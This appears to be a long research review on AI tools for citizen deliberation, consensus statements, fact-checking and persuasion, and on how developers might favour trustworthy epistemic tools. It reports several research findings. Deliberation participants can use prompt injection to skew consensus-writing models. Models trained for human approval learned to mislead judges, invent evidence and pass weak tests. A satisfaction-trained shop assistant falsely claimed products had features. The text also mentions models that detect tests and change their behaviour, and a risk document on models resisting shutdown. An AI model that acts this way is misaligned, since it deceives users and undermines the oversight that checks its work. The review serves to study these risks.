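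The method has a mathematical guarantee. Suppose some of the participants together control enough words for a statement that all of them would rate at least 6 out of 7. The process will then represent at least one of them with a statement they rate 6 or higher. This assumes that the language model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly, which no model does. Boehmer and colleagues therefore proved a weaker guarantee that allows for errors and protects participants less as the errors grow. Their working system, built with GPT-4o, represented people better than four simpler methods did on drug reviews and a Polis discussion.

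The Habermas Machine has no comparable guarantee. Its voting rule treats members' predicted rankings equally, but the single winning statement may represent some members badly. With a list, the system's success also depends less on changing anyone's mind, because Carol can have her own statement instead of accepting Asha's. But a list doesn't settle what a group should do, so a council that has to set one policy on car parks will still need a vote or a compromise.

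Producing a list still leaves a risk of misuse. A political campaign also divides its audience into like-minded groups and writes the statement each group will like best. The list puts all the statements side by side in public, whereas a campaign could send each group only its own.

### Writing an opinion to skew the result

Participants, as well as whoever runs the system, can try to manipulate it. The simplest way is to be insincere, for example by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold in the hope of pulling the compromise towards them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere, and that some might learn to influence it through repeated use. They call for research on detecting insincere opinions and encouraging honest ones.

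Participants can also write text intended to manipulate the language model itself, which is called prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied this with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. Such text can amplify one viewpoint, suppress another or redirect the consensus. How well it works depends on how opinion in the group is divided and on the style of the argument. Gudiño-Rosero also studied a defence that combines detecting suspicious text, converting opinions into a more structured form, and training the model to resist manipulation. This made the system more resistant, but it may not stop every attack.

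The members' votes offer some further protection, because a skewed statement still has to win their support. But members can only choose from the statements they see, and if one participant's text has affected all of those statements, none may be fair. A final vote like the peacebuilders' would expose a statement that most people dislike, but not one skewed in a way they found appealing.

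## Does AI help groups reason better, or only agree more?

The Habermas Machine left groups less divided, but a group can agree more without reasoning better. Suppose five colleagues are deciding whether to move their office. They might all come to favour the move because one of them worked out that it would halve everyone's commute. They might also agree because the two who objected got tired, because the proposal was too vague to oppose, or because all five believed the same wrong figure for the rent. A survey of their final opinions would show the same agreement in every case.

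Good reasoning can leave people further apart, as when someone learns that a popular policy would hurt their own town. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) therefore includes disagreement among the possible outcomes in its checklist for judging deliberation, along with whether participants recognise that disagreement as legitimate.

### What studies measure

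Studies of AI and deliberation measure at least five different things, and a tool can improve one without improving the others.

| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How close opinions are, or how many people endorse a statement | People may give in or share a mistake |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the discussion or the tool | People may enjoy hearing that they are right |
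| Knowledge | Questions with known answers | The facts people learn may all favour one side |
| Understanding of opponents | People's own ratings, or their guesses about opponents' views | People may overrate their understanding |
| Quality of reasons | Scores for how well people justify their views and respond to others | A well-argued text may rest on false claims |

Satisfaction is especially unreliable when a chatbot is involved. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes experiments in which people considered chatbots that supported their views unbiased and chatbots that disagreed biased, although both were equally slanted.

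### Similar support, better statements

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, measured support for policies and the quality of reasons in the same experiment. An AI first interviewed 90 people in the US about their lives and two issues, the minimum wage and whether companies should favour domestic job applicants over foreign ones. Then 44 university students tried to write policies that the interviewees would support. After each draft, GPT-4.1 read the interviews and predicted each interviewee's support. All the students saw how the predictions were spread, but only half could click on an interviewee and hear a 60- to 90-second recording of them explaining their view.

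The researchers had a language model score each draft for how specific it was (0 to 3), how well it was justified (0 to 2), and whether it acknowledged other views (0 or 1). They divided each score by its maximum and averaged the three results. "Raise the minimum wage to $18" would score about 0.22 because it includes a figure but no reason and no mention of other views. Adding a lower rate for small firms, a reason for the increase, and a sentence about owners' fears could raise its score above 0.8.

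| | Predictions only | Predictions and voices |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted support at the end | 70–75% | 70–75% |
| Overall quality (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Acknowledges other views (0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Specificity (0 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.68 |
| Justification (0 to 2) | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Students' rating of how well they understood others | 4.72 | 5.60 |

Both groups' statements received about the same predicted support, but the students who heard the voice recordings wrote somewhat better ones. One student who didn't hear them admitted adding more and more words to "mask the meaning of the statement".

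The improvement in reasoning was narrow, since only the differences in acknowledging other views and in self-rated understanding were clearly larger than chance would explain. Acknowledging other views accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gap in overall quality, but students who hadn't heard anyone's views had little to acknowledge. The recordings had no clear effect on how well students justified their proposals. The interviewees also never voted on the drafts, and padding that raises a model's prediction might not persuade a person.

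Several of the same researchers tested whether hearing other people's experiences helps those who lose a vote. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, randomly varied whether each of 181 participants was interviewed by an AI and whether they used a map of opinions with attached recordings. Every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the map saw the decisions as more legitimate and the other participants as more rational. But the map did not consistently make people more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, and hearing opposing views sometimes drew attention to divisions.

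This result is encouraging because nobody had to change their mind. But a government that had made a bad decision would also want the losing side to accept it. The experiment varied only the interview and the map, so it can't show whether the recordings help people tell a fair decision from an unfair one.

### Rephrasing, facilitating and showing what others think

AI can also support a discussion without taking a position in it. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, a language model suggested ways to rephrase messages in chats between political opponents. According to Enríquez and colleagues, the suggestions improved mutual understanding and made people more willing to give each other a fair hearing, but did not shift their views on policy. The lack of a shift is good news here, because it suggests that the tool improved understanding without persuading anyone.

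In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez, a chatbot asked people to set out the arguments for their own positions and gave them no new information. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they got better at seeing other perspectives, not because their arguments improved. More moderate views, like greater agreement, are therefore weak evidence that people are reasoning better.

Some AI systems do part of a human facilitator's job. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* explains that organisers usually split large assemblies into groups of six to eight, each of which needs a facilitator. In 2021, 514 Chileans discussed pensions and healthcare online for three days with an automated facilitator called Alice, which shared out speaking time and encouraged everyone to contribute. This shows that software can help run a large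 discussion, but not that people reasoned better than they would have with human facilitators.

The OECD also cites several controlled experiments in which AI facilitation made discussions more constructive, drew in more participants or helped to build consensus. In another test on the German participation platform adhocracy+, software that recommended comments to users increased participation and improved their perceptions of the discussion's quality. These results are useful, but most concern participation, perceptions or agreement.

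People also tend to overestimate how extreme their political opponents are, and accurate information about what others think can remove this obstacle to agreement. Suppose each side believes that only 20% of the other would accept a compromise, when 60% would. Neither side will propose it. Showing both sides the true figure could end the deadlock without any argument for the compromise. Enríquez and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Braley and colleagues, accurate charts of opinion increased agreement between parties and people's willingness to act together.

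Such a chart can still lead people to adopt a view just because it is popular. It also doesn't show why people disagree, which was the main complaint of the *Agora* students who saw only the predictions. A chart built on GPT-4.1's predictions would also misplace about 16 of the 90 people, because the predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions on the original proposals 82% of the time.

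### DeliberationBench and its standard

In the debate experiments, researchers could check each judge's verdict against a known answer. There is no answer key for whether a country should raise taxes, so judging a chatbot's influence on such questions requires another standard. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing it with a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin:

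1. A random, representative group of citizens answers a survey.
2. They read balanced briefing materials.
3. They discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another.
4. They answer the survey again.

The change between the two surveys suggests what the public would think if it had more time and information. If a chatbot shifts its users' views in the same direction, Hewitt and colleagues count that as initial evidence that its influence is beneficial.

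They tested this with 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed a set of proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

The conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, on both political questions and questions about how chatbots should behave. The conversations about travel showed no such pattern, so using a chatbot doesn't by itself explain the result.

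But the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but it barely changed after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, but did not test this.

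The experiment gives another reason to distrust satisfaction as a measure. Participants rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most qualities, yet the six models had very similar effects on people's views.

The standard's great advantage is that people who disagree about taxes may still accept informed discussion as a fair way to change minds. But correlation with the polls is a loose test. Suppose a poll moved opinion on three proposals by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points, and a chatbot moved it by +0.5, +1 and +1.5. The correlation would be perfect, even though the chatbot increased support for every proposal and the poll reduced support for the first. The correlation would also be perfect if the chatbot moved opinion in the same direction as the poll but three times as far on every proposal. Anyone using the benchmark should therefore also check the size and direction of each shift.

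The choice of questions also matters, because the companies that make the models have a stake in more than half of the proposals (34 of 65). These were about chatbots, including whether they should use people's past conversations to personalise their answers. The travel conversations would not reveal a slant in the models' arguments, because the participants in them never heard those arguments.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials for a poll. Poll results also go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. A chatbot might also use information that the poll's participants didn't have, and it would be wrong to penalise it for that. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

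With these limits, the standard is more useful for detecting problems than for approving a chatbot. If a chatbot repeatedly moves people in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll, someone should find out why. If it moves them in the same direction, it may have given them good reasons or only a one-sided selection of facts. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it measured opinions and users' impressions, not the quality of their reasons.

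### Should AI reveal agreement or write it?

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should discover agreement among positions people have already expressed, not generate it. A tool that shows opponents they share a view corrects their mistake about each other without persuading anyone to change position. If the tool instead writes a consensus statement, it finds a compromise for them, and they may agree without learning what they would have learned by working it out themselves. Enríquez and colleagues also cite evidence that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and vary with the order in which the model reads the contributions.

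Tessler and colleagues give the best reply, which is that tools based on voting can miss the reasons behind the votes. Suppose two people vote against a new road, one because of the noise and the other because of the cost. A map of their votes would group them together, but an expensive tunnel would satisfy only the first. Someone has to read their reasons and write a new proposal that suits both, and human facilitators can't easily do this for thousands of participants.

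Tessler and colleagues connect this to what Fishkin calls a trilemma. It is hard for a democratic process to do three things at once: include everyone, give them an equal voice, and have them think carefully about the issue. A referendum achieves the first two, and a deliberative poll achieves the last two. AI that can read and combine thousands of opinions might make it easier to achieve all three.

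The line between revealing and writing is also hard to draw. One project that Enríquez and colleagues praise used language models to write policy guidelines based on widely supported responses. Even a tool that only displays people's comments has to order them. In a 2025 experiment that Enríquez and colleagues cite, participants felt better represented when they saw comments similar to their own views before different ones.

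A ban on AI drafting would therefore give up useful compromises without removing AI's influence. The concern about lost learning is harder to answer, because neither paper tests whether people learn less from approving a machine's compromise than from finding their own. Organisers could reduce the risk by having participants discuss their reasons before they see any draft.

### Who would take part?

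People may avoid a discussion because AI is involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, three done by people and three by AI, and said after each how interested they would be in taking part. Giving a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, and also lowered ratings of how good the discussion would be.

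The effect is small on average but varies greatly between people. On the study's estimates, someone two points more worried than average about the risks of AI would lose about 0.56 points of interest, while someone two points less worried would lose only 0.04. An assembly that used AI could therefore end up with too few AI sceptics, which would be particularly damaging if it were discussing AI regulation.

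Sharoff (2026) notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that the survey did not test any AI output. People might be less wary after trying a good system, and participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But people have to decide whether to join before they can try the system.

Respondents were about as comfortable with AI fact-checkers as with human ones. They were especially reluctant to have AI summarise contributions or organise arguments, which researchers tend to see as its most promising uses.

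### What governments use it for

Summarising and sorting contributions is also the most common use in a review of 50 cases from 22 countries by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In the foundation's shorter version of the report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), 15 of the cases involved making sense of what citizens had written, nine involved chatbots and similar assistants, and eight involved translation. No more than four were mainly about facilitating discussions. The researchers found the cases through desk research and warn that they don't represent all uses of AI in this field. The OECD's full report, which has the same title, adds that most governments use these tools in pilots or on an ad hoc basis.

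The reported benefits are mostly time savings. Officials in Cambridge, England, estimated that an AI tool halved the time they spent analysing comments on neighbourhood design. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses typically takes 25 analysts three months. The government's AI unit built a tool called Consult to find the main themes in responses, and estimates that using it for every consultation would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year.

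In a test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well but was less reliable at detecting when one was missing. Such an error could remove a minority's main objection before any official saw it. Analysts also wanted more control over some steps.

Faster analysis can help officials hear from more people but doesn't make them act on what they hear. In a 2023 OECD survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. The OECD's review concludes that AI can't repair this disconnect between consultations and decisions.

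## Does building better epistemic tools also build better persuaders?

Building a good epistemic tool might do no harm, even if anyone who can build one could also build a persuader. Whether the tool helps persuaders depends on what they can take from it. They might be able to take the underlying general model, a component that developers trained for the tool, or only the behaviour of the finished system.

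### What a tool-builder adds to existing models

Developers usually build epistemic tools on existing general models. Li and Bakker, for example, used Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5-mini to write Community Notes. This did not make either model more persuasive, and a propagandist could already have used both.

Tool-builders pay to use these models, and the money could help train larger ones. But in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.8 points of persuasion. At that rate, if revenue from fact-checking customers let a company afford 1% more computation, its models would gain less than 0.01 points. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that peripheral applications have little effect on AI progress in general. These applications may attract investment, but they also draw talented people away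 from other AI work. Tools that automate research are an exception, because they could speed up AI development.

Persuaders don't need a tool-builder's help with post-training either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reply selector on 56,283 conversations. A national campaign could easily afford that many nine-minute conversations, which would cost about $170,000 at Barnes's rate of $20 an hour, not counting the engineers' pay.

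This argument excuses developers only for providing what other people already have. Someone who published a finished selector would save every later persuader the $170,000 and most of the engineering.

### Which trained parts could a persuader reuse?

| Tool | General model shared with persuaders? | Trained part a persuader could reuse | What the finished tool does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim matching | Not necessarily | Very little | Shows existing fact-checks |
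| Polis | No | None, though its opinion groups could help with targeting | Shows people's own comments |
| Forecasting aid | Usually | Little, unless it forecasts people's reactions | Gives a number, often with reasons |
| AI note writer | Yes | Predictor of which notes raters will like | Publishes short corrections |
| Debunking chatbot | Yes | None, since it is a general model with instructions | Argues for one conclusion |
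| Debate | Yes | Trained debaters and argument selectors | Argues for both sides |
| Consensus-finder | Yes | Predictor of what each person will endorse | Writes text that a group will accept |

The parts of an epistemic tool that transfer best to persuasion are those that score text by its effect on people. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts whose persuasive effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A perfect predictor would pick a draft about 1.8 points more persuasive than average. If the predictor's scores correlate with the true effects at *r*, the gain is about 1.8 × *r*, which is 0.9 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.2 points for a correlation of 0.1.

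Before releasing a component, developers could use it to score old persuasion conversations and measure how closely the scores correlate with how far people's opinions moved. The correlation should be high for a model trained to predict changes of mind, is probably lower for a predictor of endorsement, and may be almost zero for a predictor of accuracy.

Retrieval systems are harder to classify. Persuaders also need relevant facts within seconds, so better retrieval could help them fit more evidence into each reply. But ordinary search engines already provide much of this benefit. A persuader with good evidence also has less need to invent any, though it can still leave out evidence that favours the other side.

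### How training for approval can produce a persuader

Developers can also turn an epistemic tool into a persuader by accident, if they train it on users' approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training on people's ratings.)

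For the questions, the researchers rewarded answers that a reward model predicted people would approve of. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people had made in a pilot study. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

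| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more correct after training. When answering questions, the trained model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests. A faulty program by the untrained model passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

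The time limit probably made people easier to mislead, because three minutes is too short to read such long passages properly. But people often use fact-checkers because they don't have time to read the sources.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the behavior depended largely on the reward. The misleading behavior was also hard to detect automatically. One method had detected a deliberately sabotaged model's flawed programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the models that misled people.

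*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulated shop, where customers could see prices but had to ask an AI assistant about a product's features. Training the assistant for customer satisfaction made it much less honest. When it didn't know whether a product had the desired feature, it said yes 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% after. When it knew the feature was missing, it said yes 11.8% of the time before and 67.9% after. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that the training had changed what it reported more than what it knew.

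*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how people's preferences can bias a reward model and make the trained system agree with its users too much. These two experiments used small models, and leading developers now have far more capable ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### Training for accuracy instead

Rewarding a model for accuracy doesn't reward it for convincing anyone. This method needs known answers, though, which exist for maths problems and past events but not for most political disputes. It may also work less well on unfamiliar problems. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers, its reward fell more from training problems to new ones than it did when an AI judge set the reward.

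The same study suggests that rewards can matter more than instructions. Even when the prompts pushed a model towards misaligned behaviour, training made it more accurate, and it did best with a critic present. A company that tells its fact-checker to be honest but trains it on user satisfaction may therefore get one that puts pleasing users ahead of honesty.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has proposed a system that would have no reason to please anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI because its job would be to explain observations. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a more formal version:

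1. Software converts the training text into statements. If a blogger wrote that aircraft spray chemicals, the data record that the blogger wrote it, not that it is true. Only things like direct measurements and mathematical proofs count as facts.
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given the data. It has to consider whether the blogger's claim is true as one possible explanation of why the blogger wrote it.
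3. Training uses a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens after the Predictor gives an answer can raise or lower its reward.
4. Separate software decides whether to release each answer, and withholds those that the Predictor expects to cause too much harm.

Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being true, and bloggers would spread it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Seeing it on a blog should raise the probability only to about 7%. Unlike an ordinary language model, which learns to continue the blogger's text, the Predictor has to learn how weak that text is as evidence.

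Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They multiply the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small but have not measured them, and they have not yet written the software for the first step.

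The proof covers goals that the Predictor might develop by itself, but not people's misuse of an honest Predictor. The Predictor also can't replace a debunking chatbot because, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, it is not trained to hold a conversation. A chatbot that presented the Predictor's estimates would need another model to write the replies, and that model could be as persuasive as any other.

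Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, says critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio believes the Predictor can be extended into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This extension would answer the objection that customers want agents, but the system would then have to choose actions as well as estimate probabilities.

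### Is a predictor of human reactions a persuasion component?

An accurate Predictor would have to understand people, including how they deceive one another. A campaign could show it 100 leaflets and ask how likely a particular voter is to change their mind after reading each one. The Predictor could answer honestly every time, and the campaign would print the leaflet with the highest probability. The Predictor would then be doing the same job as Hackenburg and colleagues' reply selector.

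The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues includes a safeguard that withholds predictions if releasing them would affect the world unethically, for example by influencing an election. But whoever controls the software can remove the safeguard, and a campaign could hide its purpose by asking about an imaginary voter.

A predictor may need more than general accuracy to be very useful to persuaders. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a small model trained on participants' rankings predicted their rankings better than a much larger general model. Data about people's reactions therefore seem to matter a great deal, and developers can decide which of these data to collect and share.

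Some of the most promising epistemic tools need such data. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes "community notes for everything", a system that would add context to misleading material anywhere on the internet. AI classifiers would predict which notes a large majority of readers would find helpful, given the likely audience. Forethought estimates that each note would cost between one and ten cents to write, which would not be a serious obstacle for widely read posts.

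These classifiers would be less useful to a persuader than a model that predicts how much each reader will change their mind. Developers could also limit how often outsiders can use them. In the example with 16 drafts, a perfect predictor added 1.8 points. If the persuader could score only two drafts per message, the gain would fall to about 0.6 points. The limit works only while the developer keeps the predictor on its own servers and can stop people from opening many accounts.

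### Controls on finished systems

When a model refuses to promote falsehoods, its casual users lose an easy way to make propaganda. Refusals do much less to stop an organised group that can download an open model and retrain it. Refusals that are too broad also block legitimate requests, such as a health charity asking for a persuasive leaflet.

Limits on speed and length removed AI's lead over champion debaters, but the operator of an open model can ignore them. Social media platforms can enforce similar limits by capping how many long replies an account posts in an hour, whatever software wrote them, though this would not stop someone from running thousands of accounts.

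Disclosure labels depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the system, and covert persuaders won't label themselves. Labels can also lower people's resistance to persuasion, as in the studies that Tomaino describes. Disclosing the system's instructions and who pays for it would be more useful, since an "AI" label applies equally to an honest fact-checker and a slanted one.

Auditors can look for slant in a system without knowing what is inside it. One method in the *Design Sketches* is the flip test, in which auditors ask the same question twice with the political parties or companies swapped. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests checking whether a system tells different audiences contradictory things, and whether it becomes more evasive on subjects that affect its developer. Auditors could also test whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after talking to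 the AI about related ones. This test could catch a system that misleads people using only true facts.

Open models are less of a problem for auditors, who can concentrate on the few assistants with the largest audiences. A bigger problem is that the system an auditor tests may not behave like the one people use. An operator can change the instructions after the audit, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models detected tests and changed their behaviour. Auditors would need to keep sampling ordinary answers, preferably through accounts the company can't recognise.

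Readers could also protect themselves. The *Design Sketches* include a "rhetoric highlighting" tool that would mark loaded language, selective quotation and misused sources in whatever someone reads, including text from any model, open or not. Checking an hour's reading might take 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and cost at least a dollar, so the tool makes more sense for important documents than for everything. Persuaders could run their drafts through the same tool and rewrite whatever it marks. In another essay, Forethought accepts that politicians would switch to subtler language but still expects a net benefit, because removing the obvious tricks would help.

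### How developers' safety frameworks treat manipulation

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

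The month before, Google DeepMind (2026) had called the manipulation level "exploratory". Its tests measure whether a model succeeds in changing people (efficacy) and how often it tries to manipulate them (propensity). Researchers randomly assign people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or no AI, and measure their attitudes before and after. The company mostly judges the results itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that the framework has limited external accountability.

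OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its Astra model was approaching a critical level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, still applied the Preparedness Framework and concluded that Astra had reached that level. Under the 2025 categories, a model could become far more persuasive without crossing any threshold.

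Google DeepMind's approach seems better for noticing a sudden rise in persuasive ability. But a good debunking chatbot and a good propagandist would look equally dangerous on a test of efficacy alone. Measuring propensity helps separate them, and testing each model on both true and false claims to measure its truth advantage would also help.

### Can developers put the useful tools first?

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people can speed up the development of at least some AI tools. It accepts that companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become possible, so extra effort might bring a tool forward by only a few months. But when AI is improving quickly, those months could decide whether a protective ability arrives before a dangerous one. People can help by collecting training data, designing tests, improving the software around the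 models, persuading companies to devote computing power to epistemic tools, and preparing users to adopt them. One group can do much of this alone, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology usually requires many others to agree.

The opposing view is that trying to change the order in which these tools arrive is futile, because fact-checkers and persuaders both improve whenever a new general model comes out, so neither can get far ahead. Forethought considers related objections in its appendices, including that companies may already be doing the work or that new models may make it obsolete. It replies that these effects take time, and that even a temporary lead could be valuable if it came at a crucial moment.

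That reply is weaker for persuasion than for many other dangers, because AI already beats expert persuaders in text conversations. In that sense it is too late to build the tools first. But nobody has shown an AI that meets Barnes's higher standard of winning people's trust even when they know it may be lying. Developers can still try to establish trustworthy tools before such an AI exists.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that model quality was the main obstacle to epistemic tools two years earlier, but that the main obstacle is increasingly a lack of effort to build them. It predicts that as AI takes over much of this work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The remaining obstacles will be computing power, people's trust, and ground truth, meaning a way to check whether a tool's answers are right.

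Automated development would speed up work on persuaders too. Their developers can easily collect the feedback that Barnes described in 2021, and they get it within minutes. A forecaster's developer may have to wait months for an outcome, and nobody can look up whether a philosophical argument is correct.

Forethought recognises much of this danger. It warns that rewarding AI for conceptual work that people find helpful could easily train it to be persuasive instead of right. It also notes that good misinformation trackers currently require editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. If computing power can replace these, such organisations will lose part of their advantage. Forecasting is the most promising case, because forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes and a tool can earn trust through its record.

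Capability may matter less than which systems people come to trust. The weak results of campaign chatbots and of covert persuasion outside the laboratory support this view, and Forethought now expects trust to become one of the hardest parts. Good tools help people recognise other good tools, so early differences could grow. One reader of Forethought's essay on this feedback replied that motivation may matter even more. People who feel threatened tend to put loyalty to their group before accuracy, and a better fact-checker gives them little reason to change.

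A mediocre or slanted tool might also win people's trust early and then keep recommending itself over better ones. Forethought calls this trust lock-in and proposes that developers keep records that outsiders can inspect when people dispute which tools deserve trust. Organisations without the money to build leading tools could publish evaluations of tools built by others. But if developers wait for these evaluations before releasing their tools, a developer who worries less about deserving trust may release one first.
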